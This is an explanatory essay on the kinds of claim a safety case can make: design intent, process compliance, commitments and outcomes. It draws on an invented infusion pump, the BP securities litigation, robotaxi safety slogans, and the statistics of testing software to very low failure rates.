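# Design-Intent, Process-Compliance and Outcome Claims in Safety Cases

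## What kinds of claim can a safety case make?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, aircraft and some medical devices, usually for a regulator who has to decide whether the system may go into service. AI developers have begun to write them for their models. Nearly every safety case has the word "safe" in its top-level claim, but the claims under it can be about different things: what the system does, what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it, or what the maker promises to do later. These are easy to confuse, and a reader who mistakes one for another can come to believe something that nobody has argued for.

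### Claims, arguments and evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends safety cases to makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a controlled rate. Its guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is information that supports the argument, such as test data, analysis, observed facts or expert opinion. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

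*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study of aviation software guidance for the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls a claim a "constative" statement, meaning one that describes how things are and so can be true or false. It uses "warrant" rather than "argument" for the reasoning that leads to a claim, because people in the field use "argument" for both a single step and the whole case.

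Writing down the reasoning is the newer part of the practice. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that standards generally specify only the evidence a maker must produce. The committee that wrote a standard presumably had an argument in mind, but the reader has to guess what it was.

None of this makes a safety case good. A common British definition requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but Holloway and Graydon dropped those adjectives on purpose, because a document can be a safety case without being any of the three. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft it lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the accident found that the people who wrote it had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "virtually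 worthless as a safety tool".

### From the top claim down to the evidence

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump with an overdose limiter. The pump is invented, but its hazards come from the FDA's lists. The limiter is software that compares the dose a nurse has entered with a maximum for that drug, and stops the motor from delivering more than that maximum.

The top claim might be that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins starts from the same wording in a worked example about an insulin pump and first defines the terms: the pump is the one in a given design document, routine use is what the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard has been reduced as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then makes a smaller claim for each of three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. For the pump with the limiter, we need only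 follow the overdose branch, where the claim is that the pump delivers an overdose less than once in a million infusions.

No single document could establish that, so the claim has to be split again. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, splits a similar claim about a nuclear control system into the claims that the specification is adequate and that the software implements it correctly. The claim about the pump needs a third part, because a drug can reach a patient by routes that the limiter does not control.

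- The limits are right, so that a dose below them does not harm the patient. The evidence might be a pharmacists' review of every entry in the pump's drug library.
- The software enforces the limits. Here the evidence would be tests and analysis of the code.
- Overdoses that get past the limiter are rare enough. If someone hangs the pump far above the patient, the drug can run in by gravity. A nurse who enters the wrong concentration can give too much while staying under the limit. Evidence would come from hardware tests and from trials with nurses.

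In a real case each of these claims would split further, until every branch ended in evidence or in an assumption, which the author relies on without arguing for it. The author could also divide the top claim by component, or by attributes such as accuracy and timeliness. Bishop and colleagues require the argument to justify the chosen division, which is sensible because this is where omissions occur. In Hawkins's example, the list of hazards omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard already known from earlier pumps. The top claim would therefore have lacked support even if all three hazard claims had been true.

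### Four ways to call a pump safe

The maker of the pump could put its safety in any of these ways:

- "The pump is designed to prevent overdoses." This is a design-intent claim, and it is about an aim.
- "We built the pump's software to IEC 62304." This is a process-compliance claim, about a history: the steps people took before the pump left the factory. (IEC 62304 is a real international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software.)
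- "We will fix any fault within 30 days." This is a commitment, and concerns a future act of the maker.
- "The pump delivers an overdose less than once in a million infusions." This is an outcome claim. It is about the pump's behaviour.

A pump can overdose patients even when its designers' aims, its development history and its maker's promises are all in order. The designers may have meant well but set the morphine limit too high. The programmers may have followed IEC 62304 fully, but according to the summary of IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. The maker may have kept its repair promise many times because the pump kept developing faults. Conversely, a pump built in a garage to no standard might run for decades without an overdose, though nobody would have had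 much reason to expect it.

The claims also differ in when anyone can check them. An auditor can check the process claim from the maker's records on the day the pump ships. Much of the evidence for the outcome claim comes later, from hospitals, and FDA reviewers use data from pumps already on sale to test the arguments in a safety case. Nobody can check the commitment until a fault turns up. Safety cases still contain plenty of claims that can't be checked when the pump ships. Hawkins puts some of them in a separate operational argument, which claims that users have proper training and that someone audits how they use the pump. The training records and audit reports cannot exist until the pumps are in use.

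Manufacturers have asked the FDA whether they must still report malfunctions in a pump that has a fail-safe feature. The question comes close to treating a design feature as an outcome. The FDA answers in its guidance that the feature does not remove the maker's obligations under the reporting rules.

Whether all four kinds of statement belong in a safety case depends on whose definition one uses. The FDA defines a claim as a statement about a property of the system, which excludes a promise about repairs. "Designed to" is harder to classify, since it can be read as describing the pump or only its designers. Hawkins is just as strict about the main argument on risk, where every claim must concern the system or its parts. Material about process goes into a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence and context of the main one. Bishop and colleagues allow claims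 of compliance with standards, but grant that a case purely about behaviour would not need any claims about process. The stricter separation seems better, because an author who has to present a process claim separately also has to write down what it is supposed to support.

### Rules and goals

Regulators have traditionally approved dangerous systems in two ways. Under rule-based approval, the regulator checks whether the maker followed set requirements. Under goal-based approval, the maker or operator must argue that the system is safe, and the regulator judges the argument.

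The rule-based tradition is the older one and has a respectable record. Rushby gives the example of steam boilers, which used to explode often. The US Steamboat Act of 1852 required pressure tests and a safety valve, and engineering societies later wrote detailed codes. In Britain, which passed comparable laws, boiler explosions killed 636 people in the ten years from 1866 and 185 in the ten years from 1886, even though pressures had risen a lot. An 1899 assessment attributed the decline to better design, operation and technology. Bishop and colleagues think rule-based approval works well in stable environments, where following best practice could reasonably be equated with being safe. They think its weakness is that it does not always give direct evidence that the system behaves as it should.

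Goal-based approval owes much to a British committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for every offshore installation. The first regulations, in 1992, made it an offence to operate an installation without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. That fall cannot be attributed to safety cases alone, because HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) lists separate regulations from 1995 and 1996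 on fire, explosion and well design.

The two traditions differ most visibly when a company disputes a rule. After the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, the US workplace regulator proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly over relief valves that fell short of an industry performance standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most US refineries did not meet it either. *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012) argues that this defence would fail in a country with a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, because the court there asks whether the company did what it reasonably could, whatever the rule's status. Gaétan Caron, speaking for a Canadian regulator, made the same point when he told a parliamentary committee that a driver can keep to the speed limit and still not be driving safely (openparliament.ca).

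In practice regulators mix the two. Hopkins calls it a misconception that safety cases end prescription, because an operator must name technical standards in its case and the regulator can then enforce them. British nuclear regulation is non-prescriptive by design, yet its assessment principles, as quoted in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, call for compliance with appropriate standards and practices wherever a system's reliability depends significantly on software. The way software fails is a large part of the reason for that exception.

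### How software fails, and what the levels mean

A pump's battery runs down and its valves wear out. These failures happen to individual pumps at unpredictable times, and engineers can estimate their rate from experience with similar parts. Software does not wear out, so a software fault that makes the limiter let an overdose through has been there since someone specified, designed or wrote that version. Every pump with the same version will fail in the same way under the same conditions. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), part of the IEC's vocabulary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it.

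Suppose whoever wrote the limiter's specification overlooked one drug that doctors prescribe in micrograms, so the software reads its maximum in milligrams and sets the limit a thousand times too high. Neither another pump of the same model nor a backup computer running the same program would help, which is why Bishop and colleagues worry about software defects that defeat redundancy. A failure rate still makes sense because, although the software responds to a given input the same way each time, hospitals use that drug only occasionally and nurses only sometimes enter a dangerous dose of it.

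Engineers use "integrity" to mean how rarely a safety function fails. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines it, in the wording given in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs the required safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), about a factor of ten apart, with SIL 4 the highest. *Safety Matters*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives their risk reductions as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for many uses in process control.

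Calling a device "a SIL 3 limiter" is weaker than making an outcome claim, although it sounds like one. According to a note in the standard, which the OPC Foundation reproduces, a SIL is not a property of a system or component. The label means only that the system is potentially capable of supporting safety functions up to that level.

Assurance is the confidence in a claim that its evidence justifies. An assurance level sets how much evidence and checking software needs, given how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the main guidance for approving software on civil aircraft, has five levels, from Level A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effect on the aircraft, to Level E, which has no objectives. An integrity level, by contrast, is a target for how rarely the function may fail. Doing the work for a high assurance level does not guarantee a low failure rate, and *Software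 safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) calls the inductive gap between the two "large".

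## What would make a "designed to" claim false?

When a device fails, it matters whether "designed to" describes the device or only its designers' intentions. On 6 May 2010, sixteen days after an explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the BP executive Bob Dudley gave a speech in Boston that discussed the blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. "BOPs are designed to be fail-safe," Dudley said. "This Blowout Preventer was not." The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas examined the speech, among other statements, in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* (2012), after investors accused BP of misleading them. Dudley's two sentences are consistent, even though the second admits that the device failed when it was needed.

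### Three readings

The sentence "the pump is designed to prevent overdoses" can mean three things:

- The designers were trying to prevent overdoses. This is a claim about an aim.
- The design contains a mechanism, the overdose limiter, that prevents overdoses if certain assumptions hold.
- The pump does prevent overdoses, which is an outcome claim.

A "designed to" claim describes what the designers intended, so the evidence for it comes from requirements, minutes of design meetings and engineers' recollections. It would be false if, say, the company had added the limiter to save expensive drugs and nobody had thought about patients. Companies rarely build safety features that way, so the claim is nearly always true, and the maker risks nothing by making it. Overdoses are only weak evidence against it. If a pump overdosed patients for years and the company never changed it, one might start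 to doubt that anybody there was trying to prevent overdoses, but overdoses can happen even when the designers meant to prevent them.

The mechanism claim is about the design, and engineers can check it by reading the drawings and code and testing the limiter. It is false if the design has no limiter, or if an overdose gets past the limiter while all the assumptions hold. An accident alone does not show whether the claim is false, so someone has to find out what happened. If the claim depends on the nurse picking the right drug from the menu and the nurse picked the wrong one, the claim is still true.

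An accident directly refutes only the outcome claim. One overdose refutes "the pump prevents overdoses", taken literally. No maker can honestly claim that much, so a careful one states a rate, which a single event rarely refutes. If the true rate is one overdose per million infusions, the chance of at least one overdose in a million infusions is about 63%. An overdose in the first thousand would be much stronger evidence against that rate, because the chance of one is about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the maker needs about three million infusions without an overdose, assuming that infusions are independent and that staff notice every overdose.

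All this gives a writer an easy way to mislead, often without meaning to. The writer collects requirements and minutes, which are good evidence about aims, and puts them under the heading "designed to prevent overdoses". A nurse who reads the heading hears that the pump prevents overdoses. If a patient then gets an overdose, the writer can fall back on the aim and point out, correctly, that the evidence supported it. The grammar helps, because "designed" leaves out the designers and so sounds like a description of the pump. (AI developers use the same phrase about their models.)

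Attwood, Conmy and Kelly, in *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions*, list vagueness among the main faults in the wording of assurance cases, along with terms that change meaning partway through and sentences whose claim is hard to find. They also note that authors get little help with wording. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, devotes less than a tenth of its length to language.

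### Why the wording survives an accident

Philosophers who study artefacts explain Dudley's first sentence by saying that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, uses the example of car brakes. If a driver presses the pedal and the car keeps its speed, the brakes have malfunctioned, but they are still brakes. This is a malfunction only because brakes are for slowing the car, which is why a radio that doesn't slow the car hasn't malfunctioned. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, starts from similar judgements about a drill, which can be good or poor, and can work correctly or malfunction.

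An accident cannot refute a statement about what something is for. Anyone who calls the accident a malfunction has already accepted the statement. A "designed to" claim can be true even when success is impossible. People spent centuries building perpetual motion machines, and Baker is willing to say that those machines had an intended function, even though physics did not allow them to perform it. The same applies to an amulet that is supposed to protect its wearer and harm the wearer's enemies. "This amulet is designed to protect you" is true as a claim about an aim, even though no claim about a mechanism could support it.

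Baker does not call the amulet's failure a malfunction. As a first attempt, Baker defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an intended, physically possible function when a competent operator tries to use the thing under the conditions for which it was designed. By this definition, a car that has run out of fuel has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that fails to work when a two-year-old tries to use it.

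In a safety case, the maker can use "competent operator" and "conditions for which it was designed" to excuse failures, even though these qualifications seem right for cars and toddlers. After each overdose, the maker could say that the nurse lacked training on this model, or that the ward was busier than the designers had in mind. A reviewer can check whether those conditions held, and whether real wards ever meet them, if the maker wrote them down before the pump went into use. If the maker supplies them after an accident, it can choose conditions that the accident didn't meet, so no accident will ever count against the pump.

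Baker holds that anything with an intended function can malfunction, but Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that programs are an exception. In their terms, a particular object dysfunctions when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to. One screwdriver can dysfunction because it has worn out or was made with a flaw, while others of the same design work. They argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because its failures trace back to errors in the design, and the copy may be correctly carrying out a design that nobody intended.

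This disagreement is partly about the word "malfunction". Baker counts a bad design as one source of malfunction and gives the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto as an example. Whether or not a design fault counts as a malfunction, the maker of the pump can't blame one bad unit, because every copy of the limiter's code has the same faults. If the code lets an overdose through while every assumption holds, the mechanism claim is false, and the maker has only the claim about its aims left. Floridi and colleagues attribute some failures to the hardware that runs a program, which is a reason to list working hardware among the assumptions.

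They also describe a different kind of failure, misfunction, in which an artefact does its job but has unwanted side effects. A limiter with its morphine maximum set too low would reliably stop overdoses but keep some patients in severe pain. "Designed to prevent overdoses" would be true on all three readings even though the pump was a bad one.

### Assertions and promises

Some sentences about safety can't be false, because the speaker is not describing anything. The philosopher J. L. Austin contrasted constative utterances, which describe, with performative ones such as "I promise", where saying the words is a way of doing the thing. John Searle later classified speech acts more finely. In Saarland University's summary, *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts*, assertives commit the speaker to something being the case, and commissives commit the speaker to doing something in the future.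 Searle also distinguished them by what he called direction of fit. An assertion goes wrong when its words don't match the world, whereas a person who makes a promise is supposed to make the world match the words.

The kind of speech act a sentence performs depends on more than its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and has promised nothing. "The pump will stop at 10 milligrams" is a prediction when a test engineer says it before a trial, but it may be a guarantee when a salesperson says it.

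Suppose the maker of the pump promises to fix any fault within 30 days and then takes 45. It has broken its promise, but nothing it said was false. If it had no repair staff when it made the promise, the promise was insincere, which is a reason to blame the maker, but a reader of the safety case could not have discovered this by testing the pump. Holloway and Graydon define a claim as a constative statement, which is one that can be true or false. Their definition excludes the promise but includes assertions about it, such as that the maker has signed a contract with penalties for late repairs, or that it fixed each of its last 40 faults within 30 days. Attwood and colleagues similarly build claims from defined terms so that each one is a proposition with a truth value.

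A sentence like "we are committed to safety" is worse than either. It is worded as a description, though people mostly use it to reassure, as they would a promise. But it names no act the company must perform, so no later event would clearly break it.

### From "designed to prevent overdoses" to a rate

Claims about design still have a place in a safety case. Before a new pump has treated anyone, any outcome claim is a forecast, but a reviewer can already check whether a named mechanism exists and covers a named hazard.

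The Deepwater Horizon litigation suggests what such a check might have found. According to the investors' complaint, BP had agreed with the rig's owner to run the BOP with one blind shear ram instead of two, and the agreement acknowledged that this would reduce the built-in redundancy. (A blind shear ram is a pair of blades that cuts through the drill pipe and closes the well.) Another of the BOP's seals had ruptured four weeks before the explosion and nobody had repaired it. An automatic trigger, which should have fired the ram when the crew could not, had an undercharged battery. If these allegations are right, an inspector could have found the problems before the explosion by checking a list of the BOP's mechanisms and their assumptions, but not by checking the claim that it was "designed to be fail-safe".

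For the pump, the mechanism claim might read:

> The limiter stops the motor before the dose exceeds the maximum in the drug library, provided that the nurse has selected the right drug and entered the right concentration, that the drug flows only when the motor turns, and that the processor and dose sensor work.

This mechanism claim is much better than the slogan because a reviewer can check each part. For instance, "the drug flows only when the motor turns" is false if gravity can empty the bag. The claim is enough as a sub-claim if the claim above it is only that the design has a safeguard against each listed cause of overdose, or if other branches of the case argue for the assumptions. If no branch argues for them, the claim can be true even though the mechanism gives no protection.

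The outcome depends on more than this. The maximum in the library has to be right for patients, a link that a proposal for approving aircraft systems calls Intent. The list of causes also has to be complete. Attwood and colleagues work through an argument pattern for an anti-lock braking system, where a software fault could put the wrong pressure on a brake and cause a skid. The pattern has one claim that the designers have dealt with each way the software could contribute to the hazard, and a separate claim that they have identified all of those ways.

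Then there are the rates. The chance of an overdose in any one infusion is at most the sum of two parts:

> P(overdose) ≤ P(overdose while all assumptions hold) + the sum, over all assumptions, of P(assumption fails) × P(overdose if it fails)

The right-hand side is an upper bound because it counts an overdose twice if two assumptions failed together. The mechanism claim covers only the first part. Suppose the limiter is flawless, so the first part is zero, but nurses enter the wrong concentration in one infusion out of 10,000 and one in 50 of those mistakes leads to an overdose (these numbers are invented). That one assumption contributes 1/10,000 × 1/50, or two overdoses per million infusions. The maker's target was fewer than one, so the outcome claim is false even though the limiter has never failed. If the maker adds a barcode scanner that cuts wrong entries to one in 100,000, the contribution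 falls to 0.2 per million, which leaves 0.8 for everything else that can go wrong.

With numbers like these from trials, the maker could write:

> On general hospital wards, with nurses who have completed the standard training, the pump delivers more than the pharmacy's maximum dose in fewer than one in a million infusions.

The conditions have to describe the wards where the pump will be used, including the mistakes people make there. An author under pressure might add "when the nurse enters the correct concentration", which would make the rate much easier to meet but turn the sentence back into a mechanism claim.

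### "Safety first" on the road

Companies that build driverless cars have often made claims about their aims. In June 2023 Cruise, then one of the largest robotaxi operators in the US, said on its website that "safety guides everything we do, every day" and "Safety never takes a backseat". Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, quotes these lines in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* and adds that the company toned them down after serious crashes that autumn. Koopman's slides for a talk, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), group the safety pages of Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Motional under the heading "Safety Is Our #1 Priority".

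In March 2023, a software defect caused a Cruise car to run into the back of a bus. In October, another Cruise car moved off with a pedestrian underneath it, after a different car had hit her. These crashes did not show that Cruise had lied about its priorities, because a company can care about safety above all else and still build a car that fails in these ways.

Koopman does think the slogan is false, but the argument rests on financial incentives. No chief executive will bankrupt a company by spending on safety without limit, and few passengers would pay $1,000 for a ride that is marginally safer than a $20 one. Investors did not put more than $100 billion into the industry to save lives at a loss. This is evidence about what people want, which is the right kind for testing a claim about aims. Koopman grants that many of these companies take safety seriously, but objects that after an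 exaggerated promise, they lose trust each time a car does something frightening.

Koopman suggests replacing the phrase with "We are committed to transparently meeting the safety requirements of all our stakeholders." One reader commented, fairly, that this is too long and sounds like corporate speak. It is also still a commitment. Koopman then wants companies to choose safety metrics for each group affected by the cars, set thresholds and keep publishing the results, which is the more valuable part of the proposal. "We met the threshold for cyclists this quarter" would be an assertion that somebody could show to be false.

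Waymo, which is on Koopman's slide, has also published something much more precise. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and describe the form that claims take in Waymo's safety case. Each testing method has an acceptance criterion, a result that the cars must achieve. The claim at the top is that the criterion gives an explicit way to evaluate how the cars will perform without a human driver. Two subclaims support it:

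- the criterion is reasonable;
- the method provides credible evidence that the cars meet it.

For collision avoidance, the criterion is that Waymo's driving system does at least as well as a computer model of an attentive human driver in each predefined group of scenarios and of road users. The claim that the system meets this criterion would be false if it did worse than the model in any group. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and that the evidence is weaker for the most severe crashes. Their template has columns for limitations and rejected alternatives, which they added to counter the tendency of safety cases to include only favourable evidence.

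The template does not let an outsider check the claims, because its evidence column links to internal documents. Favarò and colleagues describe their paper as presenting methods, not results. The criterion compares averages, so no single crash could show that it was unmet. Koopman considers this a gap in such claims, because a driver with an excellent record still isn't allowed to run a red light. In his slides, he calls for a separate requirement that the cars avoid negligent driving. He also asks which human driver a company means when it compares its cars with humans. A 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between US states.

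### What a court will treat as false

In US securities cases, judges have to decide which safety statements could be false, because investors can sue over a false statement but not over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. In the BP case, investors challenged 46 statements, by the court's count. The case had not reached trial, so Judge Keith Ellison had to take the investors' factual allegations as true and ask which statements those facts would contradict.

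BP's many announcements that safety was its "number one priority" did not qualify on their own. Ellison, quoting an earlier case, held that general talk of progress was "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable" for an investor to rely on. BP's statements about progress on specific recommendations did qualify. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker made ten recommendations, and BP repeatedly told investors that it was making progress on them. The first required managers to match their message on safety with their policies and actions, so evidence about those actions could contradict BP's statements. Ellison added that even a promise of progress can become misleading if a company repeats it until it amounts to a statement of current compliance.

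Numerical claims were the easiest to test. In its response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, BP stated that it could recover 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day. The investors alleged that the well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day and that BP was recovering only 15,000 after seven weeks. Ellison found this specific enough for the claim to go forward.

The investors failed in their challenge to a statement by BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, that a new operating management system was "designed to bring greater consistency to our operations". They argued that BP followed laxer rules in the Gulf than in Norway or Britain. Ellison answered that they had identified no defect in the system and had not alleged that BP failed to introduce it. In Ellison's view, their real complaint was that the system was not strict enough, and BP had never told them that it would apply the strictest rules everywhere.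 The investors did better with Dudley's Boston speech, but because of a different passage, in which Dudley had called the rig's safety record excellent. Ellison gave no separate view on whether BOPs are designed to be fail-safe.

A finding of puffery means that no reasonable investor would have relied on the statement, not that the statement was true. The vagueness that protects a company in court should therefore count against the same sentence in a safety case, where a regulator is supposed to rely on what it reads.

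Other courts have made similar distinctions. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* reports that an appeals court let investors sue over specific statements about BP's 2006 pipeline spill in Alaska and over one about BP's compliance with environmental law, but not over the chief executive's remark about "world class" leak detection. In a case against the coal company Peabody, a New York judge let investors' claims about a fire in one of its mines proceed and dismissed the rest as puffery, forecasts or opinion, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022).

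Twelve of the 46 statements in the Texas case survived Ellison's first ruling, according to a 2013 ruling in the same litigation, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*. Investors who had bought shares before the spill and said BP had misrepresented its safety procedures were never allowed to sue as a class. Simpson Thacher's *Fifth Circuit* (2015) explains that the appeals court saw no way to measure their damages across the whole group. BP's $175 million settlement the next year, announced in its *Deepwater Horizon* (2016), covered only people who had bought after the explosion.

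## Why do standards ask for a process when the goal is an outcome?

Ideally, a maker would test its numerical outcome claim before patients or passengers depend on the system. This is feasible for an infusion pump. But for the computers that fly an airliner, the most often quoted target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and no maker can run a test long enough to show that its software meets that target. This is the main reason standards for critical software mostly regulate how people develop it.

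A much laxer target would be hard to defend. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even if the target is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### How long the test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A clean test counts as evidence for a low rate because a system with a high rate would probably have failed during it. To claim with confidence 1−α that the rate is below r, the maker needs a test so long that a system failing at rate r would survive it with a probability of only α:

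> e^(−rt) = α, so t = −ln(α)/r

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the maker needs about 3 divided by the target failure rate in failure-free hours. The three million failure-free infusions for the pump came from this formula, with infusions in place of hours. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 billion at 99%. A single computer would need some 340,000 years to run 3 billion hours. If it failed once in that time, the requirement at 95% would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, assuming nobody changed the software in response.

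*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, gives the best-known figure of this kind, 114,155 years. The target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, with ten units running at once, the first failure would come after a billion hours on average, which is 114,155 years. A single unit would take over a million years. Habli and colleagues quote the figure as the time needed to show one failure in a billion hours, which is also correct if only one unit is tested.

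Even this is optimistic, since 114,155 years is only the expected wait for the first failure. Butler and Finelli need to wait for three failures to tell a system that meets the target from one that is ten times worse, if the test's error rates are to be 5% and 1%.

One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time, which helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with one input a day, running each test in a tenth of a second cuts the time needed to reach their target to 16 months. The pump's limiter also receives inputs infrequently. A rig that simulated ten infusions a second would get through three million in three and a half days, although somebody would have to choose doses that nurses really enter and know the right response to each. Flight control software takes in ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room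 for speeding up.

Another idea is to find and fix faults until the failure rate is low enough, and predict the final rate from the trend. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so progress slows. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for a program from an earlier experiment and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met their target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

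Redundancy does not remove the difficulty of showing by testing that a system is reliable enough. If three teams write the same program and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer, the system fails only when two versions are wrong together. If the versions failed independently, the system could be extremely reliable even if each version were fairly unreliable. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A maker could try to measure how often this happens in its own system, but if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would most likely miss them.

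Littlewood and Strigini describe the same limit in terms of belief. They show that an observer who initially knows nothing about a program, and sees it run for a billion hours without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another billion without failing. Anyone who wants more assurance than the test provides must already have believed the program was reliable, and would need good grounds for that belief. They conclude that even if developers did achieve such dependability, nobody would know until the product had seen "a very great deal of operational use". In their view, better mathematics would not help much because there is too little evidence.

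This problem applies to extreme targets. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. The reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually demonstrated this rate by statistical testing. So a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by adding other protections and setting a less strict target for the software.

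### The operating history in IEC 61508

Some software has been running for years before anyone proposes it for a safety function. Annex D of Part 7 of the electronics standard IEC 61508 gives advice on using that history as evidence. It lists how much failure-free operation would justify each safety integrity level (SIL), measured in demands for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and in hours for functions that run all the time.

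| Level | Target: one dangerous failure in | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10 to 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 to 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300 | 460 |

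The figures follow from the formula, with r set at the strict end of each band. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the table with one different entry, 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That must be a slip, because 95% confidence already takes 3 million hours, and higher confidence always takes longer.

The strict end requires ten times as many hours at every level as the lenient end, which *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives a possible reason for using the strict end, which is that a component should use up only a tenth of the failures allowed to the whole safety function. The confidence level matters less than the choice of end. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which cuts the 30 million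 hours for SIL 2 to 12 million.

A successful product can accumulate enough operating hours for the middle of this table. Ten thousand devices running for a year accumulate about 88 million hours, enough for SIL 2 if none fails. A new product has no such history, and Daniels and Tudor point out that the count restarts whenever the software changes, unless the maker can justify carrying over the old hours. A pump maker that releases a fix every few months may never accumulate enough hours.

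### Do the hours mean what they seem to mean?

Daniels and Tudor argue that the statistics are misleading even when enough hours have been recorded, because the formula holds only if the chance of failure is the same every time the software runs. They think this is seldom true.

In one example, a program adds one to a counter on each run. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, after which it wraps around to zero and the program gives a wrong output. The program therefore works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run. In another example, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020.

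The formula holds up fairly well in these examples. At 95% confidence, 65,535 clean runs support a failure rate below about one in 22,000, and a program that fails once in every 65,536 runs meets that bound. But the clean runs don't justify believing that the next run will be fine. The leap-day example is more troubling when there are many copies. A thousand copies would have collected 35 million clean hours by 28 February 2020, enough for SIL 2 in the table, and all of them would have failed the next day.

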